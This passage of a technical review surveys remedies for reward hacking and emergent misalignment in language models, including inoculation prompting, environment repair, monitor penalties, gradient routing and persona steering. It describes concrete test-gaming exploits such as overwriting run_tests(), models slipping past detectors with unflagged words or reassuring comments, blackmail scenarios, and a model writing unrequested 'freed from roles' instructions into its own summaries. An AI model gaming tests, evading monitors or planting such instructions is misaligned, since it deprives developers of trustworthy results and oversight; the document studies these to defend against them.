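But a distinctive training prompt isn't enough to produce the effect. Wichers and colleagues tried unrelated instructions, such as one not to write code in C#, which had much less effect. Tan and colleagues tried a placebo that closely resembled a successful prompt but didn't mention the flaw in the code, and it didn't work. If models simply tied whatever they learned to an unusual prompt, these instructions should have worked too, and the capitals should have disappeared along with the Spanish.

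The k in the formula gives a more direct comparison. It would be near zero if the model changed only when the instruction was present. Wichers and colleagues estimated k for 32 combinations of training data, prompt and trait in GPT-4.1 mini and found values consistently close to 1. The traits were all matters of style and tone, such as optimism and brevity, so the estimate may not hold for misalignment.

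*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* measured emergent misalignment in three models with 6.9 billion weights each. Two had been through alignment pretraining, in which developers select the pretraining text to encourage aligned behaviour, and one had ordinary pretraining. Without inoculation, 6.6–7.3% of answers showed emergent misalignment. With a strong inoculation prompt, the rate was 0.2–0.3% in all three models. Some of the protection persisted even when testers used the inoculation prompt again during testing, which suggests that tying the trait to the prompt explains only part of the effect.

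The same study concludes that the two methods do not interfere, because the effect of inoculation differed by at most 3 percentage points across the three models. That margin is loose when the whole effect is under 7.5 points, though the final rates were very close.

The evidence favours a mixture of two outcomes from the previous section, in which the disposition is either never acquired or confined. Training with the prompt probably teaches the model less of the trait, and some of what it does learn is tied to contexts that resemble the prompt. The character explanation needed a separate test, which reinforcement learning experiments provided.

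### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

Both October papers used only supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the responses it trains on, so an instruction to cheat also produces more cheating. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) developed a variant called recontextualization, in which the model responds to one prompt and is then trained on that response with a different prompt. For example, the model could answer an ordinary prompt, and the developer could then train it on that answer paired with a prompt that permits cheating. Tan and colleagues cite the work as showing that recontextualization can reduce specification gaming, which is close to reward hacking.

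The best-known results for inoculation in reinforcement learning come from Anthropic, which has begun using it to train Claude, according to Dubiński and colleagues. Outsiders can't rerun Anthropic's experiments, but they can run the open-source version that Jose and Stastny (2026) built in *Shallow Beliefs*. Jose was also one of Tan's co-authors, so the replication is independent of Anthropic but not of the people who developed the method.

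They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so an honest solution would usually fail. The model could cheat by hard-coding the expected outputs or by ending the program before any test ran, and the system prompt described both tricks. To inoculate the model, they added either a line saying that the only goal was to pass the grading script, or a request to reward hack because this would help developers find weaknesses. In another condition, they patched the environment so that neither trick worked. They did five training runs for each condition.

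The misalignment score averaged ten measures. Eight came from an automated auditor that put the model through a range of scenarios. The other two tested whether the model would use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and whether it would frame a colleague to increase its own influence.

Models that learned to cheat without inoculation became more misaligned, with scores from 0.25 to 0.36 across the runs. Inoculated models also cheated, but they scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Patching the environment kept broad misalignment about as low as inoculation did, and it also kept the model from learning to cheat.

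Inoculation had only a fairly small effect to prevent. Excluding the blackmail test, which critics consider unrealistic, learning to cheat raised the average score only from 0.265 to 0.298. The experiment also covers only one model and one environment. Jose and Stastny mention another open-source replication, by Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, which found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models it tested. So the reinforcement learning evidence that outsiders can check is mixed.

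### When documents replace the prompt

Jose and Stastny mainly asked whether a developer could inoculate a model before reinforcement learning, without changing the training prompts. They generated about 56,000 documents, or about 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as helpful because it exposes flaws that developers can fix. One was a fictional magazine article from 2035 about how the industry came to value reward hacking. They fine-tuned Llama on these documents mixed with ordinary text, then put it through the same reinforcement learning, with four runs per condition.

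The documents seemed to work. The model spoke more favourably of reward hacking than the original model did, including when another model argued against it and when judging examples of its own cheating. If the character explanation is right, such a model should be able to learn to cheat without concluding that it is malicious.

The model became more misaligned instead. The four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than every run that had learned to cheat without them. A permutation test, which measures how often randomly relabelling the runs would produce a difference at least this large, gave p = 0.008, the lowest value possible with so few runs.

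Training on the documents had already done some harm before reinforcement learning began, mostly on the blackmail test, where the score rose from about 0 to about 0.9. But that doesn't explain the whole difference, because even excluding the blackmail test, cheating raised the document-trained model's score by 0.134, about four times the rise in the original model. When Jose and Stastny trained the document-trained model in the patched environment, its score rose by only 0.036.

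This is a problem for the character explanation, at least in its simple form, because the model expressed the belief that was supposed to protect it and was not protected. Jose and Stastny suspect that pretraining had already linked reward hacking with bad character, and that 200 million tokens were too few to undo a link built from hundreds of billions or more. In a second experiment, which supports their suspicion, they wrote documents linking reward hacking with a preference for judging actions by their consequences, a link the original model didn't have. After learning to cheat, the model favoured that kind of ethical reasoning, so documents could evidently create a new association even though they had failed to override an existing one.

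The character explanation can still hold if the associations that steer learning differ from the opinions a model expresses. But then a developer can't check the protection by asking the model what it thinks of cheating. The explanation based on the training prompt fits the result more easily, because documents change the weights used in both training and testing. That leaves no instruction to remove afterwards and nothing for the model to associate the cheating with. Prompted inoculation still worked on the document-trained models, although one of the two prompts became unreliable.

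### Faults that nobody has named

To write an inoculation prompt, the developer has to know which trait to describe. Wichers and colleagues list this as a limitation, and their method of choosing prompts also requires a way to measure the trait. A general description, such as "malicious" or "an unusual token", was enough in some experiments, but those used simple, uniform data. Jose and Stastny cite earlier work by Jose in which complex traits needed much more specific prompts. A subtle cheat may look like a flawed but honest attempt, and a general permission to cheat may not make clear which part of the response it covers.

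A developer could add a general inoculation prompt to all its training data as a precaution. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of the intended skills when they inoculated clean data, though in the Reddit experiment the model became worse at following instructions. That makes broad use practical, but a general prompt still isn't specific to a particular cheat. The developer can write a precise prompt about any cheat it found in the predecessor, but that prompt may not cover a different one that the successor discovers during its own training.

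## Repairing the training environments that rewarded cheating

Environment patching removes the reward for cheating, whereas inoculation prompting lets a model cheat during training and is meant to limit what the model learns from it. Patching is the most direct of the three remedies and doesn't depend on any theory of personas. However, developers must find the loopholes first, and the repair only affects later training.

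### How a repair changes the reward

The developer searches training transcripts for attempts that scored high without doing the task. It then repairs the task or the grader, checks its other environments for similar flaws, and retrains.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes an environment in which a small open model, Qwen3-4B, solves programming problems and a function called `run_tests()` checks its answers. But the model's code can define its own `run_tests()`, which replaces the real one. For example, if the problem is to find the median of two sorted lists, the model can write a wrong solution, add a `run_tests()` that checks nothing, and pass.

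An answer earns 0.5 points if the code compiles and another 3.0 if it passes the tests. The training method has the model answer each problem 16 times and compares each score with the group's average. It then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

Suppose two of the 16 answers are correct, two are wrong but overwrite the tests, and the other twelve are just wrong. Before the repair, the correct answers and the overwriting answers all score 3.5. The average is 1.25, so training reinforces both kinds equally. After the repair, the overwriting answers score only 0.5, like any other wrong answer. The average falls to 0.875, so training slightly discourages overwriting, and the correct answers are further above the average than before.

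The developer could load the real `run_tests()` after the model's code, so that the model's version no longer replaces it. That would stop this exploit but not others. The model could still end the program before any test runs, as in the environment that Jose and Stastny built, or redefine equality so that every comparison succeeds. A sturdier repair is to run the tests in a separate process that the model's code can't alter. The developer also has to check its other programming environments, because several may share the faulty template.

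Some exploits are too rare to find by reading transcripts. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, has a method for estimating how likely a model is to use an exploit while the behaviour is still rare. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on examples of the exploit, then have the original model continue from reasoning that the copy wrote. Early in training, the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude, so a low estimate isn't a good reason to leave a loophole open. The method also needs examples of the exploit, so it only works for exploits that somebody has already thought of.

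Repairs are harder when the reward involves judgement. Wong and colleagues also built an environment in which the model writes short biographies and earns points for detail, accuracy and quality. It learned to invent facts because the extra detail gained more points than the falsehoods lost. To fix this, the developer would have to change how much each criterion counts rather than correct a faulty line of code, and the new weighting could also be exploitable.

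### Penalties and screening

A developer can also leave the loophole open and use a detector, often called a monitor, to catch attempts that exploit it. It can subtract points from the attempts that the detector flags, which is a penalty, or discard them so that they don't affect training, which is screening. In the programming example, the scores would be:

| Answer | No remedy | Repair | Penalty of 3.0 | Screening |
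|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, overwrites tests, detected | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Discarded |
| Wrong, overwrites tests, missed | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

With a perfect detector, this penalty produces the same scores as the repair. But as the last row shows, a missed cheat still earns full reward under a penalty or screening, while a repair works even when nobody notices the attempt.

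If the detector's misses are random, they may not matter much. A cheat earns 0.5 points if caught and 3.5 if missed, so if the detector misses one cheat in ten, cheating earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points on average. Wong and colleagues estimate that, at the point where cheating usually spreads, an honest attempt earns more, about 1.25, even after some mistaken penalties.

But suppose the cheats the detector misses all contain a reassuring comment about why the tests were replaced. A model that always adds the comment earns 3.5 every time it cheats. Attempts with the comment score above average, so training reinforces them, and the penalty selects for cheating the developer can't see.

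Ward, Hu and colleagues deliberately produced this effect in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026). In one toy environment, a very small model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and a flawed grader gave extra points for emphatic words. A detector flagged "actually", "exactly" and "quite" but not "indeed". After training with a penalty, the model consistently used "indeed".

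They found much the same in a larger model, Qwen3-8B, which solved arithmetic puzzles and returned a test along with each solution. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by deleting the rule that it may use each number only once, or by swapping in an easier puzzle. The detector caught every case of the always-passing test and nothing else. With a penalty for detected cheating, the model stopped using that trick but deleted the rule in about 26% of its attempts. A developer relying on the detector could have concluded that the model no longer cheated. Ward and colleagues chose settings in which penalties fail this way, so their results don't show how often it happens in practice.

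### The Qwen3-4B experiments

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an earlier study by Wong, Engels and Nanda, compared penalties, screening and inoculation prompting. It tested them in the programming environment and in one where the model answered medical questions and got partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. Models trained with the best remedies performed about as well as models trained without the loophole, with no significant increase in cheating.

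The team's first programming experiments, with three runs per condition, show how much the results depended on the detector. Before training, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. It cheated in about 79% after training with the loophole and almost never after training without it. When the team used the true labels as a perfect detector, a penalty kept cheating at about zero and screening kept it at 0.9%. The models trained with these two methods also solved somewhat more problems than the model trained without the loophole, though the team didn't establish why.

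A real training run has no such labels. When a language model judged the answers, it was right only about half the time during training. Penalties based on its verdicts still gave some protection, but two of the three screening runs ended in widespread cheating. Screening with a poor detector may also discard most of the honest answers, so the cheats it misses make up a larger share of what the model learns from.

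Inoculation prompting did worse in these runs than the better detectors. Some inoculated models rarely cheated once the prompt was removed, but others cheated almost all the time. The prompt that protected best also reduced programming performance the most. These results don't contradict the evidence that inoculation can prevent broad misalignment, because the team measured only cheating.

Detectors did worse in the team's later experiments, which used ten runs per condition. The team tested a large Qwen model as a judge and a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations of the model being trained. The model consistently learned to cheat despite penalties from either detector. A probe had worked well in the first experiments, but it was trained on examples of the same cheat, while the new one was trained on other data. This probably explains much of the difference.

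The models got past the judge with simple tricks. Explanations after the code appeared in 5% of cheating answers without the judge and 29% with it, and printed test results rose from 5% to 21%. A model got past the probe first by using cheats that the probe already missed. Later its activations also changed, so the probe gave the same text lower scores than before training.

A detector used in training may therefore provide poor evidence about the finished model, and using a different one afterwards may not solve the problem. In three of the runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30% to 34% for three other judges that were not used in it.

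Wong and colleagues found that more capable judges held up better and that heavier penalties suppressed more cheating. But under the heaviest penalties, which rose with the detector's score, the model ended up giving only wrong answers in 40% of runs. A stronger judge, a more sensitive threshold and easier problems together reduced agreement with wrong medical guesses to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and cut fabrication in the biographies by 86 percentage points.

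Without a detector, all the runs on hard programming problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% of those on easy ones. When the model can often earn the reward honestly, it gains less from cheating. Developers repairing an environment should therefore also look for tasks that are impossible or far too hard, since cheating may be the only way to score on them. Wong and colleagues conclude that monitoring is "not a substitute for careful environment design".

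### Putting the cheating in weights that can be deleted

Detectors make mistakes, but a developer can use one without letting it affect the reward. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to control which part of a network learns from which data. Ward and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning and called their version GRAFT.

One method freezes the original model and adds two sets of new neurons, one for behaviour to keep and one for behaviour to delete. Both sets are active while the model attempts its tasks. Both learn from an attempt if a detector doesn't flag it, but only the set intended for deletion learns from a flagged attempt, at double strength. After training, the researchers delete that set.

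The model still gets its reward when the detector catches it cheating, so training doesn't favour cheats that the detector misses. Alongside the main training, the researchers separately train the set they intend to keep, usually in an environment with no loophole, so that it can work alone later.

In the arithmetic puzzles, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts while both sets were active. After the deletion it almost never cheated, and its success rate on a version of the task with no loophole was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. The deletion alone doesn't explain this, because when both sets were trained on every attempt, the model still cheated about 22% of the time after one was deleted. Tricks that the detector couldn't catch never became common in the GRAFT runs, probably because the always-passing test already earned full reward, so the other tricks added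 nothing.

Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on recordings of other models doing programming tasks. Half of the recordings contained cheating, but the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. When told to cheat on 99 new tasks, the trained model never did, while the original model and one trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on about 30%. With only 99 tasks, the trained model's true rate could still be about 3%, and the researchers did only one training run. Developers also may not want a model that ignores such an instruction.

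Deleting the weights trained on flagged cheats gives better evidence that the tendency to cheat is gone than good behaviour alone, because the developer can compare the same model before and after the deletion. But an unflagged cheat trains both these weights and the ones that are kept, so some of the tendency can remain. The deletion can also remove useful skills.

In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) compared GRAFT with several kinds of inoculation by fine-tuning Gemma-4-31B on programs with hard-coded answers. After GRAFT, the model hard-coded 2.3% of its answers, compared with more than 5% after inoculation. However, it wrote correct code 32% of the time, compared with 63% to 67% after inoculation. GRAFT training failed on a Qwen model, leaving it almost unable to write correct code.

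GRAFT also has to be in place during training, so it could help a developer train a successor, but it can't separate out what a finished predecessor has already learned.

### Does closing the loophole remove the disposition?

There is a good argument that a trait that never earns reward has no cause to arise. Qwen3-4B learned almost no cheating in the environment without the loophole. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, patching the environment kept broad misalignment low, and misalignment also didn't rise in runs where the model never discovered the cheat. *A quick list of reward hacking interventions* adds that training that produces reward hacking probably also increases the chance of training-gaming, where a model performs well in training to serve some other goal. If so, repairing the environment could help prevent training-gaming as well as cheating.

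The argument is too strong as a general rule, though. The insecure-code models praised Nazis even though nobody trained them to, because the trait came along with something that training did reinforce. The screening runs with a perfect detector had a milder version of this problem. Screening removed every successful cheat, yet cheating still crept up because the screening didn't count answers that solved the problem correctly and also overwrote the tests as cheating. Those answers kept their full reward and became more common.

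A disposition to cheat can also come from an earlier stage of training. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduced the arithmetic puzzles, reports that removing cheating examples from the fine-tuning data kept cheating near zero throughout later reinforcement learning. The loophole remained, but the model rarely tried it, so there was little cheating to reinforce. If a developer repaired the environment but left such examples in the data, the model could start reinforcement learning already inclined to cheat and look for other loopholes.

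The argument therefore holds if the successor starts from weights without the disposition, its training data doesn't teach the disposition, and no remaining reward favours it or anything closely related. A developer can check the starting weights and the data at least roughly, but can't check the rewards completely without knowing every loophole.

Repairing the environment also doesn't change a model that has already finished training. The developer could train the predecessor further in the repaired environment, but that may not undo much of the cheating. Suppose all 16 of its answers to a problem are wrong and overwrite the tests. After the repair they all score 0.5, so none is above or below the average and the model learns nothing from them. This could realistically happen, since the models that learned to cheat in Jose and Stastny's experiments did so nearly 100% of the time by the end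 of training.

If the model sometimes answers honestly, further training should gradually make overwriting rarer on those problems. But programming tests don't score the advice the model gives to someone unhappy in their marriage, so any broad misalignment would fade only to the extent that it depends on the habit of cheating.

Repairing an environment can make attempts to cheat harder to detect. A model that solves the problem and also overwrites the tests still gets full marks, while one that overwrites the tests without solving the problem looks like any other model with a wrong answer. The Qwen3-4B team couldn't rule out that the model trained without the loophole was still trying something similar. Developers should therefore keep counting attempts after a repair, even though they no longer work.

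The arithmetic puzzles give some idea of what might happen if a repair leaves loopholes that nobody has found. The penalty there removed the reward for one trick but not for the others, much as repairing one loophole out of three would, and the model switched to another trick.

The predecessor may also be better at finding new exploits than a model that never cheated. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. Fine-tuning OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models on some of the exploits made them more likely to use exploits not in the training data. Qwen 3 models showed a significant increase only when explicitly prompted to cheat. The effect varies between model families, but it is a reason to retrain from a checkpoint saved before the cheating began rather than continue from the predecessor.

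### Instructions that a model wrote into its own summaries

The case for repair is weakest when nobody knows what reward produced the behaviour. OpenAI described an example in September 2026. An AI agent working on a long task can run out of room for its earlier work, so it writes a summary and continues from that, a process called compaction. Willison (2026), who blogs about AI and software, quotes OpenAI's account of a model that had to add a feature to a web service during reinforcement learning.

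The model summarised its work and added instructions that nobody had given it. It wrote that the summary's reader, which would be the model itself, was "freed from the roles and identities that bind other chatbots" and did not answer to corporations or governments. It then returned to the task without mentioning the instructions and left them out of a later summary. OpenAI observed no difference in the model's behaviour in that attempt. It said that adding such instructions was extremely rare and occurred in a separate training run from the one that produced the final version of its Astra model.

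It is hard to see how the added text could have earned any reward. The model may have picked up the style from its pretraining data, or the behaviour may be a side effect of something else that training rewarded. In either case, the training environment has no obvious loophole to close.

If a developer in this position fixes a bug in the software that handles the summaries and the strange instructions stop appearing, that would be weak evidence that the bug caused them, because most samples wouldn't contain such a rare behaviour anyway. If it had appeared in one summary in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 clean summaries to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all. To show that the bug was the cause, the developer would have to put it back and find that the instructions became more common, which also takes a very large number of summaries. Without that evidence, the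 developer can't explain the behaviour and has little basis for predicting whether the successor will do the same.

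## Steering a model away from misaligned persona directions

Persona steering acts on a model's internal signals, so it might help even when nobody knows what reward produced a behaviour, as with the instructions that OpenAI's model wrote into its own summaries. A developer who can find a signal that rises when the model behaves maliciously can try to lower that signal without knowing what raised it.

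### Two ways to find a direction

A language model splits text into tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers. After every layer, the model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model used in many of these experiments, has 28 layers and over 3,500 numbers in each list. A direction is a fixed list of the same length. An activation's component along a direction is a single number that measures how strongly the activation points that way.

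The simpler method compares averages. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced it for character traits in *Persona Vectors* (2025). As Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) explain in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, the model answers the same questions under two system prompts, one telling it to be evil and the other telling it to be helpful. A second model throws out answers that don't fit their prompt. The developer then averages the activations over the remaining answers and subtracts:

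v = (mean activation for evil answers) − (mean activation for helpful answers)

Suppose each activation had only three numbers, with a mean of (4, 1, 2) for evil answers and (1, 1, −2) for helpful ones. The difference is (3, 0, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The middle number of v is 0 because both means have the same middle number.

This method captures any difference between the two groups. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) builds its directions from 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers and warns that these directions may also encode differences in content or style. For example, if the evil answers were more theatrical than the helpful ones, v would partly measure theatricality.

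The other method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. It turns an activation h into a list of strengths, nearly all of them zero, and uses these to approximate h:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction the autoencoder has learned, called a feature or latent, and each a is the strength of the corresponding direction. Because only a few features can be active at once, many represent something recognisable. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

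In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, or on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and recorded which features became more active on 44 test questions. They tested the 1,000 features whose activity rose most and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding any one of these to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations made them less misaligned.

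The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotes from morally dubious characters and to prompts that use role-play to try to get past a model's safety training. Many of the others respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns such characters in pretraining and that fine-tuning on bad advice amplifies them, which fits Evans's explanation of the insecure-code results.

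### Subtracting the direction while the model runs

To steer a model away from a trait, the developer subtracts the direction from the activations at one layer, for every token:

h' = h − αv

Here α is the steering strength. With v from the example and an activation h = (2, 5, 4), the component along v is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4. If α is 4, then h' = (−0.4, 5, 0.8), and its component along v is 0.4. Adding αv instead of subtracting it strengthens the trait.

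Steering subtracts the same amount whatever the model is reading. When the model reads a recipe, its activations might have a component of only 0.5 along the persona direction. Subtracting 4 would lower that to −3.5, probably well outside the range that later layers usually receive. This may be why strong steering makes models incoherent. Wang and colleagues chose the strongest setting that kept incoherent answers at or below 10%. According to Kaczér and colleagues, steering at that setting reduced misalignment by around 85%.

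*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) tried the same approach on four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice had made 17% to 35% of their answers misaligned. Subtracting a single well-chosen feature could reduce that rate to about 1%, but the models remained as incoherent as before.

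Subtracting a misaligned persona direction at run time doesn't change the model's weights, so however well it works, it only blocks the persona and doesn't remove it.

Subtracting the same αv from every token is equivalent to changing a constant in the layer, so a developer could make the steering permanent by writing that change into the weights. Nobody could then switch it off by accident. But whatever produced the malicious component would still be there, and the subtraction would only reduce the component by a fixed amount. If that amount were 4, a prompt that raised the component to 9 would still leave 5.

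### Adding the direction during training

In preventative steering, the developer instead adds the malice direction during training, so that h' = h + αv, and stops adding it afterwards.

A simplified example shows why this might help. Suppose the training answers are malicious, and the model fits them best with a component of 5 along v but starts with a component of 1. Ordinary training would raise it by 4. Steering with α = 3 brings the component to 4, so training adds only 1. Steering with α = 6 brings it to 7, so training lowers the model's own component from 1 to −1, and the model is less malicious than at the start once the steering stops.

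*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) measured which way training pushed the activations in Qwen2.5-7B. Training on evil answers normally pushed them further along the evil direction, but adding that direction during training, which is called preventative steering, made training push them back. This reversal explains only part of the protection, because preventative steering still gave some protection, though less, when the researchers removed the push along that direction.

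Kaczér and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B with four datasets of 5,400 training examples each. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, first to general questions and then to questions on the subject of the training data.

| Training data | General, no defence | General, inoculation prompt | General, preventative steering | Same subject, no defence | Same subject, preventative steering |
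|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 51.6 | 51.3 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 22.7 | 3.9 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 9.8 | 0.2 | 51.7 | 29.7 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 17.9 | 1.8 | 16.8 | 6.2 |

Preventative steering reduced broad misalignment by about 97% on average, much more than the inoculation prompt did, although each figure comes from a single training run. The insecure-code model wrote insecure code as often as before. In the other three subjects, the model learned less of the narrow bad behaviour, which helps if that behaviour is part of the disqualifying finding. Kaczér and colleagues consider this a drawback because the steering stops the model from learning some of what is in its data.

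Preventative steering can also keep a model from learning harmless things. Grant and colleagues wrote their evil training answers entirely in capital letters and measured how often models trained with each defence used capitals. An undefended model scored 92 out of 100 for evil and used capitals 99% of the time. Preventative steering cut the evil score to 37.5 but also reduced the use of capitals to 51%. Stronger steering almost eliminated the evil, but the model no longer learned to write in capitals. Inoculation prompting involved about the same trade-off.

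General ability holds up better. Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering because it preserves accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested it at a range of strengths while training models to flatter users or make things up. MMLU scores stayed between 69.6% and 70.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and 58.0% and 62.9% for a Llama model.

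The steering only partly suppressed the traits. Training without steering had raised them to between 89% and 100%, and at the highest steering strength they were still between 28% and 95%. Steering also changed how often the models refused harmful requests. Steering against fabrication made the models much harder to misuse. On one benchmark, harmful requests to Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 4% of the time, down from 72%. Steering against flattery made the Llama model slightly easier to misuse, raising the success rate on the same benchmark from 8% to 12%. These were also single runs, but a developer who checked only the target trait and MMLU would have missed both changes.

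The results in reinforcement learning are worse. Kaczér and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on school maths, which normally raised its accuracy from 66% to 91%. When they added the evil direction at a strength of 1, accuracy stayed at 66%, and at a strength of 5 it fell to 38%. An inoculation prompt did no harm. Steering probably disrupts the model's reasoning, leaving few good attempts to reinforce, whereas in supervised fine-tuning it can't spoil the training answers.

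This experiment used one small model and harmless problems, so it doesn't show whether steering would prevent misalignment in reinforcement learning. But it does mean a reviewer can't assume that the strong fine-tuning results will hold in the kind of run they are most likely to be asked about.

In principle, preventative steering could still do more than block a misaligned disposition. The developer tests the model without the added direction, so a good result depends on the weights. If the developer steers from the start of training, the model may never acquire the disposition.

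Preventative steering may also reduce a disposition the model already has. Grant and colleagues first trained models to be evil and then trained them further on evil answers. In the most evil model, adding the persona direction during this second stage left the evil score 61 points lower than continuing without it. Inoculation with prompts drawn at random from a set of three lowered the score by less than one point. In a milder model, preventative steering reduced the score from 34 to 2, while inoculation with a single fixed prompt lowered it by only about 9 points on average. This is a considerable advantage over inoculation for a developer who wants to treat a predecessor and continue from its weights. However, the scores come from answers to only 20 questions, which is too narrow a test to establish that the disposition has been removed.

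### Further training on good answers

A developer can also fine-tune a misaligned model on good answers. If Wang and colleagues are right that bad data amplifies a toxic character, good data should make that character less useful for predicting the next word, so training should lower the feature's activity.

Researchers trained a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on 6,000 insecure programs on secure programs instead. After only about 120 examples, its misalignment score was 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, with a score of 0.5%.

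Retraining on good data could in principle remove the misalignment, since it changes the weights and leaves the developer with nothing to keep running afterwards. But on a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original levels even after longer training. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that good data from another subject mainly suppresses the broad misalignment, while good data from the same subject does more to reverse the original training. That would fit Dubiński and colleagues' finding that particular cues could still bring out misalignment after harmless fine-tuning.

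A change that takes only 120 examples may also be easy to undo. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Emergent Mirage* by training Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. In their initial results, misalignment dropped sharply after 40 safe examples and stayed low even when they trained the model on the risky advice again. A developer planning to continue training from a treated model would want that kind of resistance.

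The treated model's resistance to risky advice depended on the length of the answers. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once Rao and colleagues made them similar in length, risky advice could misalign the treated model again. They report that the very fast recovery also largely disappeared. They used one family of models and mostly one dataset, so their results don't refute the GPT-4o experiment, but any claim of rapid repair should include the same check on length.

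### Does one direction carry the disposition?

Steering would be most convincing as a remedy if a single direction accounted for all of a model's misalignment. Some results come close to showing this. Soligo and colleagues, whose work Wang and colleagues summarise, found a direction by averaging the activations of one misaligned model. Adding it to an aligned model made that model misaligned, and deleting it from many other misaligned models that had been trained differently made them more aligned. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature active in every emergently misaligned model they examined.

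Vetter and colleagues found that adding a single feature could cause more misalignment than fine-tuning did. In Gemma 3 27B, adding one feature linked to prompts for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant made 62% of answers misaligned, while the most effective fine-tuning reached 35%. Among the features that fine-tuning had changed most, randomly picked ones almost never had such an effect.

However, these results show that a direction is sufficient to produce misalignment. To remove the disposition by suppressing one direction, a developer needs to know that misalignment can't occur without that direction, and the evidence for this is much weaker. Of the 126 features that Vetter and colleagues selected for testing, 25 could induce misalignment. The three strongest in Gemma 2 produced different kinds of misalignment: one led to fantasies of ruling the world, another to rigid rules about men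 and women, and the third to rhetoric about mobilising the masses.

A feature that was good at inducing misalignment wasn't always good at suppressing it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, the features that induced it most strongly did not consistently realign the fine-tuned models. Adding a feature that fine-tuning had weakened sometimes worked just as well. In Llama, strengthening a feature related to the assistant's role cut misalignment after bad medical advice from 23% to under 2%. Misaligned training evidently weakens good features as well as strengthening bad ones.

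If the disqualifying finding is about reward hacking, suppressing the toxic persona could leave much of the problem in place. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on programming tests. The resulting model scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but it more often gave confident answers that required tools it didn't have, and more often removed safety checks that got in the way of its goal. Adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o didn't increase the false claims about tools, but adding a feature related to deception did. A feature related to descriptions of crimes was the most effective at getting the model to remove safety checks.

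Models can also represent broad and narrow misalignment separately. Soligo and colleagues found directions for specific kinds of misalignment as well as the general one. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo's group later argued that models become broadly misaligned because this takes a smaller change to the weights than misbehaving on only one subject, and is more stable. Penalising a model for drifting too far from the original can prevent broad misalignment, but the misalignment appears after a little training without the penalty. A developer who suppressed only the broad direction might therefore leave a narrow habit that later training could broaden again.

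Further training can also bring misalignment back after a direction is blocked. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a penalty on features linked to misalignment. The penalty worked for one pass through the training data, but misalignment returned when training continued, even when the researchers froze the layers after the block. Further tests suggested that the earlier layers had learned to carry the misalignment through other features.

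*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues' penalty on trait directions failed for much the same reason. It also reports that deleting the persona component during training still prevented misalignment after a second pass through the fine-tuning dataset. That is encouraging, but the test is small compared with a frontier training run. Preventative steering may be less prone to this kind of evasion because it supplies the trait during training, which reduces the pressure on the model to learn it another way.

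### Preventative steering as a form of inoculation

Preventative steering closely resembles inoculation prompting, but uses a steering direction instead of an instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) builds such directions from inoculation prompts by comparing a model's activations under prompts that bring out a trait with those under prompts that suppress it. The similarity between the methods raises the question of whether steering shares inoculation's main weakness, that some of the trait may survive and return in contexts that resemble training.

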